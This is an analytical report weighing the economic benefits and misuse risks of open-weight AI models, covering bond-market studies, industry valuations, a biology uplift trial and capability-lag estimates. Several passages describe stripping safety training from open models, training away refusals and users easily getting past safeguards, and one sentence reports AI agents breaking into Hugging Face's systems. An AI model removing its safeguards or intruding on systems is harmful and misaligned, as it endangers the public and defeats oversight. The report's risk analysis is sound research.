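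Long-term yields fell by around 0.1 percentage points. Very few random sets of dates produced a change as large over a window of 15 trading days on each side. The falls were concentrated around 17 releases at which users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved their expected date for general AI earlier.

Björkegren repeated the event study with open models included. The sample has 47 releases, 23 open and 24 closed, and the window is again 15 trading days on each side of a release. Long-term yields fell by about 10 basis points around the median closed release and rose by about 10 around the median open one. With all the releases pooled, the net change was close to zero.

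Regressions that allow for overlapping windows give slightly larger figures for 30-year bonds, with a fall of 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and a rise of 11 to 15 around open ones. The difference between the two groups is the firmest result, and it persists when Björkegren shortens or lengthens the window. The evidence for a rise around open releases is weaker. If open releases had no effect, a change this large would occur by chance about 4 to 8 percent of the time (p-values of 0.04 to 0.08). In the 2023–24 releases alone, the rise is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

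Open models also tend to be less capable than closed ones and more often come from Chinese developers, but neither factor accounts for the pattern. Splitting the releases by test performance, by distance from the best model at the time, or by the shift in forecasts for general AI did not produce a comparable difference. Among the open releases, those from Chinese developers looked much like the rest.

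The windows still overlap heavily. There are 47 windows of 31 trading days in less than three years, so the average day falls in about two of them. The windows also contain other economic news. The method assumes that this news does not systematically coincide with open or closed releases, but with so few releases, a chance coincidence could affect the estimate. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 dates for Meta and DeepSeek to their list, yields still fell around the releases that brought forecasts for general AI forward, though the result was less statistically significant. They did not estimate the open releases separately, so this neither confirms nor refutes Björkegren's result.

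### Why higher yields do not measure a benefit

Suppose the rise around open releases is real. Whether it is good news depends on why investors want a higher return. The standard model that Andrews and Farboodi use gives, in simplified form:

yield after inflation ≈ ρ + γg + δ

- ρ is impatience, the return people want merely for waiting.
- g is the expected yearly growth of consumption.
- γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Andrews and Farboodi set it at 2.
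- δ is the yearly chance of an event after which financial assets no longer matter.

People who expect to be richer later have less reason to save, so faster growth lowers bond prices and raises yields. The problem is that δ covers two opposite events: human extinction, after which nobody is left to collect on a bond, and unlimited abundance, in which the money from a bond buys nothing its owner lacks. Both prospects make saving less worthwhile, and they have exactly the same effect on yields in the model.

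The table shows what a rise of 10 basis points could mean. The first three rows follow from the formula, and the last two come from rival explanations.

| Explanation for the rise | What investors would have come to expect | Good or bad news? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth | 0.05 percentage points more growth a year | Good |
| Abundance | A yearly chance 0.1 percentage points higher | Very good |
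| Extinction | A yearly chance 0.1 percentage points higher | Catastrophic |
| More borrowing by firms that want to build on open models | More investment now | Depends on what the investment yields |
| Weaker government finances | Slower growth, and less tax revenue to repay debt | Bad |

The same movement in bond yields is consistent with either a higher risk of extinction or faster economic growth. If it reflects an extra 0.1 percentage point chance of extinction each year, then with 8 billion people alive, that means 8 million expected deaths a year, a loss of 8 trillion dollars a year at 1 million dollars per statistical life. If it reflects faster growth, a world economy of roughly 100 trillion dollars gains about 50 billion dollars in the first year, and more later.

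The implied beliefs are also too large to take literally. If each of the 23 open releases had raised the yearly chance of abundance or extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the total increase would be 2.3 points. For their 30 closed releases, Andrews and Farboodi calculate a total drop of 2.93 points in that chance or 1.47 points in yearly growth. They consider other explanations partly because these drops are so large.

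Ordinary and inflation-protected bonds that pay out on the same date would become worthless together after extinction or in a world of abundance, so a change in δ alone should move both prices by the same proportion. Andrews and Farboodi found that the ratio of the two prices changed at long maturities, so extreme outcomes cannot fully explain the price changes around closed releases. Björkegren found that expected inflation rose around open releases and fell around closed ones, which suggests that extreme outcomes cannot fully explain the changes around open releases either. Yields on inflation-protected 30-year bonds rose only 7 to 9 basis points around open releases, and this estimate is less certain.

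Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth raises the US government's tax revenue much more than its spending, which makes its debt safer, so investors accept a lower yield. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would lower yields by about 70 basis points if markets fully took it into account. Under this explanation, which reverses the usual reading of yields, the fall around closed releases is good news about growth, and the rise around open ones could be bad news. Andrews and Farboodi doubt this explanation because the price of insurance against a US government default showed no clear pattern around the releases they studied.

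Even a correct explanation of the yields would not give a value for B in the formula. Bond prices reflect the expectations of people who trade bonds, and do not separately measure cheaper software for a small firm or deaths in a country with little money to invest. They also respond only to surprises. If investors already expected Meta to publish a model, yields might not move on the day of release, however much good or harm the model later did.

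## Surveys, analogies and benefits without a price

The financial estimates that companies cite most often in favour of open models come from surveys of businesses and studies of open-source software, the freely available code inside most commercial programs. The surveys did not measure what openness itself contributes, and the software studies rely on an assumption that fits AI models badly. Some benefits without a price, such as safety research and the spread of power among more companies and countries, may matter more than any of the benefits in these estimates.

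### The report that Meta commissioned

In May 2025, the research arm of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, published *The Economic and Workforce Impacts of Open Source AI*, which Meta commissioned. *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (Nagle, 2025) describes the report's aim as capturing existing evidence from industry, academic and open-source research, so the report is largely a review. Frank Nagle also co-wrote the study of OpenRouter prices and the software valuation that is the source of the report's best-known number, so the three are not independent.

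Meta's *New Study Shows Open Source AI Is Catalyst for Economic Growth* describes the respondents only as organisations in "diverse global industries". The table lists the announcement's main figures.

| Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 89% of organisations that use AI use open-source AI in some form | Whether they use it, not what they gain |
| Two-thirds of organisations believe open-source AI is cheaper to deploy | Opinions about cost |
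| Companies would spend 3.5 times more without open-source software | Software in general, not AI models |
| A reduction of over 50% in business unit costs | AI in general |
| Wages up to 20% higher for workers with AI skills | AI in general |
| $150–260 billion for health care and $170–290 billion for advanced manufacturing | McKinsey's projections for AI in general |

The respondents are probably right about price, given the gap on OpenRouter, but their answers don't show how much they saved. The last three rows would belong in B, the benefit side of the formula, only if nobody could use AI without open weights. If a hospital saves $1 million with an open model and would have saved $900,000 with a closed one, openness is worth $100,000 to it.

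The 3.5 figure changed meaning as people repeated it. ITPro's *Meta faces new 'open washing' accusations with AI whitepaper* reported that organisations using closed AI models could expect to spend three and a half times more on software than those choosing open ones. The original calculation did not compare open and closed AI models.

It is also unclear what respondents meant by open-source AI. Amanda Brock, chief executive of the advocacy group OpenUK, told ITPro that Llama does not qualify as open source because its licence restricts some commercial use. A company that runs Llama and one that uses only a free programming library could both have answered yes, but a ban on publishing weights would affect them very differently.

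Meta and the Linux Foundation have since published similar reports on other regions. One found that 76 percent of Indian startups use open-source AI (Linux Foundation, 2026). Another projects 3.8 trillion dollars in productivity gains by 2038 for the Asia-Pacific economies in APEC (*APEC economies turn to open source AI for sustainable growth*, 2025). Spread over 13 years, that would be about 290 billion dollars a year, eight times what Nagle and Yue estimate developers worldwide spent on language models in 2025. Productivity gains can exceed spending, but closed models could presumably deliver some of those gains too.

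### How 4 billion dollars of code becomes 8.8 trillion

Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou (2024) produced the 3.5 figure in *The Value of Open Source Software*, which the Linux Foundation sponsored. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) and Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, describe the method:

1. Find out which packages of open-source code companies use. The data came from firms that scan commercial software for outside code, and from scans of nearly nine million websites.
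2. Count the lines of code in each package, estimate the hours needed to write them, and multiply by programmers' wages. Rewriting every widely used package once would cost 4.15 billion dollars.
3. Multiply the cost of each package by the number of companies that use it. The total is 8.8 trillion dollars.

The second total is about 2,100 times the first, and that ratio is the average number of companies using a package, weighted by the package's cost. The ratio is nearly the same for the ranges, which are $1.2 to $6.2 billion for one rewrite and $2.6 to $13.2 trillion for all of them. The third step doesn't measure what the code is worth to the companies that use it.

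Suppose a package would cost $100,000 to write and 2,000 companies use it. The method gives it a demand-side value of $200 million, which assumes that without open-source software all 2,000 would write their own copy. In practice, one company would write it and sell it to others, and some would manage without it.

Whitacre, a software developer who has tried to estimate the value of open source, makes this objection. He accepts the 4.15 billion dollars but considers the 8.8 trillion irrelevant. He points to an appendix in which Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou assume that a single firm recreates each package and charges for it, and arrive at 177 million dollars. That looks too low to measure the whole loss, because it is about 4 percent of the cost of writing the code once. A seller would need to receive that sum every year for decades to recover its costs.

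Another problem with the 3.5 figure is that it combines a one-time cost with a single year's spending. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou added the 3.4 trillion dollars that companies spent on software in 2020 to the 8.8 trillion it would cost to rebuild code that took decades to accumulate. The total is 12.2 trillion, about three and a half times actual spending. If companies spread the rebuilding over ten years, they would spend about 1.26 times as much a year as they did in 2020, even if every one of them rewrote everything it used.

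Other studies tried to measure the effect of open-source software on the economy directly. The European Commission estimated that it added 65 to 95 billion euros to the EU economy in 2018, when companies there invested around 1 billion euros in it. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2 percent of national GDPs in the long run, which would be 2.2 trillion dollars a year in a world economy of 100 trillion. The paper uses figures for open-source software because few studies have examined the economic effect of open-weight models.

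### Why model weights are not like code

Applying the replacement method to models greatly overstates their value. If a model cost $100 million to train and 10,000 companies used it, its demand-side value would be $1 trillion. Without that model, though, the companies would rent a closed one rather than train their own. Nagle and Yue estimate that renting closed models would cost all users of hosted open models together at most $1.23 billion more a year.

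The difference exists mainly because language models have close substitutes. A program may call an open-source library in thousands of places, so removing it can mean rebuilding the program. Switching to another language model also takes work, but usually much less.

Free weights also save users less money than free code does, because models cost more to run. Most open-source code runs on computers that its users already own, whereas a large model needs specialised chips or a host that charges for them. A model release also loses its economic value much sooner. Companies still run code written decades ago, but a leading model may fall behind its rivals within months. Scientists who need the same model for years are an exception.

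Improvements also spread differently. When a programmer fixes a fault in an open-source package, the fix usually goes into a shared version that everyone can install. People who fine-tune an open-weight model mostly produce separate versions, and they cannot rebuild the original without its training data. Even so, the software analogy may understate what developers learn from each other's published models.

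### Transparency, local control and dispersed power

Governments have had to judge the remaining benefits without an estimate of their total value. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act as capabilities grow.

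Transparency means that outsiders can examine a model without asking its developer. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Anyone with enough hardware could still test them. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared how well open models from several developers resist attempts to make them misbehave, and rated OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the safest. Such a ranking can help buyers choose a model, and it gives developers near the bottom a reason to improve.

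The available counts measure activity. Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, and GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier. To put a value on transparency, someone would have to count the faults that outsiders found only because they had the weights and estimate the harm that fixing them prevented.

Part of that harm would come from openness. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, one team removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. This result is a useful warning to anyone deciding whether to publish the next model's weights, but it would matter much less if nobody published weights.

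Local control means that a hospital, bank or ministry can run a model without sending its data to another company, and can keep running it if the supplier raises prices, changes the model or withdraws from the country. This benefit should be fairly easy to price, because some organisations pay more to run a model themselves than a hosting company would charge to run it for them. The extra amount they pay is a minimum estimate of what control is worth to them, but neither the OpenRouter records nor the surveys include it.

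Dispersal of power is much harder to value. If only three or four companies offer capable models, they can decide who gets access, on what terms and for which purposes. A government that controls those companies gains the same power. Open weights give everyone else a fallback. They may also make it harder for a small group to seize political control using AI that nobody else has, though only if the open models are nearly as capable as the group's own.

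The evidence for dispersal is mostly indirect. GitHub reported a surge in contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America, and attributed it partly to open AI tools. The models still come from a few companies, which can stop publishing new ones at any time. Chinese developers now make most of the open models that scientists choose.

Releasing a model's weights also gives power to people the developer never meant to help. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. A method that counted every additional user as a benefit would include such users.

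### Do safety researchers use the largest open models?

The benefit to safety research could be larger than all the others. Outside researchers can retrain an open model however they like, remove its refusals to see what it can do, and study the internal activity that produces its answers. If their work makes people even slightly less likely to lose control of a much more powerful AI system later, the benefit could be very large. Lowering the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average, worth $8 billion to $80 billion at $1 million to $10 million per statistical life. However, the one-in-a-million figure isn't based on any measurement, and open models might instead raise the risk, because the same access helps researchers make AI more powerful.

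A common objection is that open weights help safety research, but the largest ones do not. In mid-2025, critics saw little sign that safety researchers were using the full versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Researchers instead used models such as Alibaba's QwQ, with 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's answers. If small models provide most of the benefit, developers could publish those and withhold the largest, which would probably be the first to give real help with a biological weapon. Developers could also leave virology out of a small model's training data at little commercial cost, since customers who want broad knowledge mostly choose large models.

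The objection rested on an informal look at recent research, and some who raised it expected larger models to become more useful as the software for studying them improved. This seems to have started happening. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) examined 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, including gpt-oss-120b. But 17 of the 23 had no more than 32 billion, and one study cannot show which models the field as a whole uses.

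Researchers would lose less without large open models if findings from small models hold for large ones. *Position* (2025) argues that they often do. It calls for requiring leading AI companies to release small "analog" counterparts of their closed models, and cites evidence that tools for interpreting a model's internal workings and methods for editing its stored facts carry over between models.

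*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* found no general relation between size and safety across the models it tested. Larger models were less safe within the gpt-oss, Qwen and Llama families, and among models trained on R1's answers, but safer within Google's Gemma family. Testing only the smallest Qwen model would therefore make the largest seem safer than it is. The two papers are compatible, because a research method can work at every size even when its measurements differ. Small models may be enough to invent a technique, but researchers still need access to a large model to find out how it behaves.

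### What special access to closed models could provide

A developer could give approved researchers that access without publishing the model. They could use a closed model with its refusals switched off, retrain it on the developer's servers, and run experiments on its internal activity without copying the weights. One team has already done research of this kind through a developer's fine-tuning service, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*.

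Special access could therefore replace much of what large open models offer safety research, especially if developers also published small ones. It would also let researchers study the most capable models, which are rarely released openly. Repeating an experiment years later would require the developer to keep old versions running, which costs money but is feasible.

Independence is harder to secure, because a developer that grants access can refuse critics, limit what they publish or end the arrangement after an embarrassing result. A law could let a regulator choose the researchers, but an approval process would still miss people nobody thought to approve, such as a student with an odd idea or a team in a country without good relations with the developer's government. Publishing a model's weights requires no such selection. Nobody knows how much of the most useful safety work comes from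 people an approval process would leave out.

Research access would not help a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines. A developer could license the weights to that hospital under contract, but every copy would increase the risk of theft. Research access would also not create competition between hosts, though a closed developer could choose to charge less.

Of the benefits of open weights, dispersal of power is the one special access is least able to provide. A company or government that needs permission to use a model can lose that permission, most likely during the kind of dispute where it would need its own model.

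## Tests and trials of what a released model adds to misuse

Some evidence on harm comes from experiments that measure how well a model performs dangerous tasks, or how well people perform them with its help. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested a version it had deliberately made dangerous and concluded that the model would add little to what other open models could already do. In the largest laboratory trial, AI models gave novices no clear advantage, but the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of their success. Open models now match closed ones after roughly four to seven months. These results don't give the probability of an attack, which also depends on how many people try.

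### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before an open release, developers have usually tested how often the model refuses harmful requests. They learn little about an open model this way, because an attacker can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, instead tried to make a copy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible. They trained it to stop refusing, then to score as high as possible on biology and cybersecurity tests. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise and millions of dollars for computing but could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI did not release the altered copy.

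The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. For the biology tests, o3 too was run in a version without refusals. OpenAI had judged o3 below the "High" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level in biology when it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four more biology tests.

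| Compared with | Tests | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI's four biology tests | One point higher on one, lower on three |
| o3 | SecureBio's four biology tests | About level on average |
| Three other open models | OpenAI's four biology tests | About level or slightly higher on three, clearly higher on one |
| DeepSeek R1 with web browsing | SecureBio's four biology tests | About 3 to 5 points higher |
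| o3 | Cybersecurity tests | Level or lower |

Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to publish. One reason for release was that the altered model scored below o3 on OpenAI's own tests. Since o3 was below High, gpt-oss presumably was too. The other reason was that other developers had already published models nearly as capable, so withholding this one would have kept little capability from attackers.

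The first part is less convincing on SecureBio's tests, where the altered model matched o3. A model can match o3 and still be below High, but the scores do not show how far below. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, a newer closed product, as High in biology.

The second part is better supported, because OpenAI did not alter the rival models in the same way. Worst-case versions of those models would probably have scored higher, which would mean gpt-oss adds less than it appears to. However, two of the three rivals came out too late for SecureBio's tests, so the outside comparison covers only DeepSeek.

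The study also tested one inexpensive safeguard. OpenAI had cut the amount of text from several biology datasets by about half when training gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology questions as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that cut. Leaving out more might work better. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites other experiments in which filtering the training data greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks.

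### How small steps add up

Small steps in capability can add up to a large increase, as five open models from 2025 and 2026 illustrate. The table gives their scores on the Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and is produced by the research organisation Epoch AI.

| Open model | Release | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, updated version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 139.2–148.2 |
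| Qwen3-235B | July 2025 | 145.8 | 142.3–153.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 143.3–152.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 145.1–154.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |

No step is larger than 3.6 points, and each model's range overlaps with the next one's. Any of the last four developers could have said, with some justification, that its model was about as capable as an open one already available. Yet the total rise over eleven months was 9.4 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures general ability, but scores on biology tests could also rise in small steps like these.

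Wallace and colleagues warn that open releases could reach the High level in this way and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

A limit on total risk, the remedy in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, works only if it stops the first developer that would cross it. Once one model above the limit is public, the next developer can again say that its release adds little, and it may be right. A single company's policy therefore cannot prevent risk from accumulating, but a limit agreed on by companies or imposed by governments could. Wallace and colleagues think that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace.

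### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work, which a model's high scores on biology questions do not show. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience up to eight weeks in a well-equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI models. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen requests, which makes the trial more relevant to open models, whose users can switch off such filters.

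Participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff told them what to achieve but not how. The main measure, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance, was whether a person completed the three core tasks. Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five people without them (6.6 percent) did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

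Other measures suggested that the models helped. People who had them succeeded more often at four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. They also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that a model multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

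If 20 percent of novices succeed at a task without a model, the central estimate is that 28 percent succeed with one, but the interval runs from 15 to 52 percent. The models may have made novices somewhat less successful, perhaps by giving them wrong answers, or they may have more than doubled their success rate. The analysis gives an 85.5 percent probability that the models helped at least a little. The trial therefore only weakly supports the claim that they were useless, but it is better evidence against very large effects, such as a fivefold rise in success per task.

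The interval is wide because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8 percent of people to complete the core tasks without models and 40.4 percent with them. Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12.0 percent without models and 27.0 percent with them. Because so few people completed the tasks, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. These wrong predictions are also a reason to be careful with experts' forecasts of how much AI will help attackers.

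Some of the difficulty came from how people used the models. Forty percent of participants with access never uploaded an image, so the models had no images of what was going wrong on the bench. But people who used the models more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could check. The models also often recommended the wrong materials on one task, which a novice is unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

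Participants in the trial also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, as they would in a real attempt. These steps would make success rarer for everyone, and the trial does not show whether a model would help with them.

All the models in the trial were closed, but open models have since reached similar scores on Epoch's index. GPT-5, which participants could use in the trial's last few weeks, scores 150.0, and Kimi K2.6 passed that in April 2026. If the index is a fair guide, the trial is rough evidence of what a novice could do with a downloaded model from about that date.

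### Newer evidence comes mostly from computers

Novices gain much more from models when the whole task can be done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts using only the internet had also attempted four of the sets, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything they could from the models.

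The two studies are compatible because they tested different abilities. A model can give a novice the right answer to a written question, but the novice still has to recognise a failing experiment and have the manual skill to fix it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory problems in writing. Very few of Hong's participants finished, even though their models were already strong on such written tests.

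*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, describes the evidence on laboratory help as mixed. It suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. It also cites work where current models gave accurate guidance through a whole procedure of concern. The models in Hong's trial did less well on some tasks, but the newer result shows only that the instructions were right. Repeating Hong's trial with 2026 models, and adding a group of biology students, would be much more informative.

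Nearly 90 percent of participants in Zhang's study said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. This weakens the case against open models, because publishing the weights of an equally capable model adds less risk if closed models protect this information poorly.

### How far open models are behind

The capability lag shows how soon anyone is likely to be able to download a model as capable as today's closed models. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months in its study of 2023 to 2025. This method favors open models because it counts a statistical tie as catching up. Requiring a strictly higher score gives a lag of six months.

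Two government bodies separately tested the cyber capabilities of open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two Chinese models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI put the lag behind the frontier at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 the same month and published the results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its research on the subject, has a newer figure for GLM-5.3.

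| Source | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | Best available each day | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cybersecurity tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
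| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Most of these figures may understate the lag, because open models tend to do worse on tests their developers could not have prepared for. On GPQA, a public science test, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4 and the closed model Mythos Preview at 92.9. On a private CAISI programming test, the models scored 41.7 and 80.1. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months. Epoch adds that closed developers do not always release their best models, so the true frontier may be further ahead.

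Open models can also improve suddenly while their lag behind the leading models stays steady. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. With a lag of four to seven months, open models would match them between August and November, but AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether they will. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a joint UK and US test found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models.

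AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities. Estimates for an engineered epidemic require the time between the first closed model that gives novices substantial laboratory help and the first open model that does the same. Epoch's general index is only a rough guide to that interval.

### What a few months buy and cost

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards. Four months is long enough to repair a known flaw in a program. It is probably too short to replace a hospital's old computer systems or to develop and stockpile a new vaccine, so the lag helps less against an epidemic than against a cyberattack.

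Publishing a security fix early can also shorten the time defenders have, because the fix shows attackers where the fault was. Epoch AI's page summarises an October 2026 report in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

During a deliberate delay, users must keep using older open models or pay more for closed ones. The OpenRouter study estimated that open models save their users $350 million to $1.23 billion a year. Losing every open model for four months would therefore add about $120 million to $410 million to their bills. Delaying only new models would cost less in the short run, because the existing ones would remain available.

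Some of the users who would have to wait are defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Z.AI had published the model only in June 2026, so with a four-month delay Hugging Face would have had to use something else in July. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in the article, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A delay helps slow-moving defenders most if they have access to closed models and use the time, but it hurts capable defenders who rely on open ones.

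### How many people would try?

All these studies measure what a model can do, or what people can do with it. The chance of a catastrophe also depends on how many people attempt one. Suppose each serious attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and a model raises that to 1.42 in 1,000. With ten attempts a year, the added yearly chance is 4.2 in 1,000. With one attempt every ten years, it is 4.2 in 100,000, a hundred times lower. Replacing 1.42 with 2.62, the top of Hong's interval, would raise the added chance less than fourfold. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that uncertainty about the number of attempts can matter more than the trial's wide interval.

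A model might also increase the number of attempts. In Hong's trial, people with models were more likely to start the tasks. If the same is true of people with bad intentions, more of them will try, and comparing only success rates leaves out that part of the risk.

The studies also assume different attackers. OpenAI's study assumes one with expertise and millions of dollars, while Hong's assumes a novice with free use of a good laboratory. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* argues that developers often leave such assumptions unstated, and proposes describing an attacker by technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These descriptions would make it easier to see which results apply to the same kind of attacker, but would not show how many such people exist or whether they want to cause an epidemic.

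Good test results are also weaker evidence than bad ones. The taxonomy paper quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the testers did not find the best way to draw it out.

Data on the use of open models are of little help in estimating misuse. Casper and colleagues report more than 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face, and thousands of open text models that people have altered to remove safeguards. Neither figure shows how many people intend harm, since one user can download a model many times and many people dislike refusals for innocent reasons.

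## Forecasts and risk models: from capability to expected deaths

The formula for a release's net value includes the added yearly chance of a catastrophe and the number of people it would kill. Laboratory trials cannot measure either, and no terrorist has yet caused an epidemic, so the estimates come from expert forecasts and from models that multiply several guesses together. The largest expert survey and the most detailed risk model available both suggest that capable AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3 percent or less to 1 percent or more. Neither estimates the effect of open-weight models separately from that of AI in general.

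### Why the short record is weak evidence

If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. ChatGPT came out almost four years ago. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 99.6 percent if the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, and 96.1 percent if it is 1 percent. Both rates make that outcome very likely, so the lack of a catastrophe so far is little evidence for one rate over the other.

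The last column of the table gives the probability that someone should still assign to the higher rate if they at first thought the two rates equally likely.

| Years without a catastrophe | Chance of this at 0.1% a year | Chance of this at 1% a year | Remaining belief in the 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.6% | 96.1% | 49% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 48% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 60.5% | 39% |
| 300 | 74.1% | 4.9% | 6% |

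For a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, annual probabilities of 0.1% and 1% mean 10,000 and 100,000 expected deaths a year. The 1% rate would become implausible only after about 300 years without such a catastrophe, and AI models will not stay the same for that long.

Forecasts of rare catastrophes are also hard to check. If one forecaster puts the risk of an epidemic in 2028 at 0.3 percent and another puts it at 1.5 percent, the year will probably pass without one, and both forecasters will remain about as credible as before.

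### The survey of experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) summarises a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Twenty-seven of the experts knew both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the others knew one of the two. All the participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios in which AI models had reached a certain level of ability by early 2026.

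The median expert put the annual chance at 0.3 percent, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent, or one every 67 years, if a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The questions on this test are about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong, and some include images. The estimate rose by a similar amount for several other abilities, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

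An extra 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, because every epidemic the survey counts kills more than 100,000 people. At 1 to 10 million dollars per statistical life, the loss is at least 1.2 to 12 billion dollars a year. The true figure would be higher, since some of these epidemics would kill millions.

In April 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the best team. Open-weight models were probably close behind, since OpenAI's altered version of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's biology tests that summer.

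It doesn't follow that the yearly risk is now 1.5 percent. Most participants expected models to match the virologists only after 2030. When they imagined this happening by early 2026, they may also have imagined AI advancing much faster in general, so part of the 1.2 points may come from other things such AI could do. The early result may instead mean that the test was easier for models than the experts had assumed, which would make matching the virologists a weaker sign of danger.

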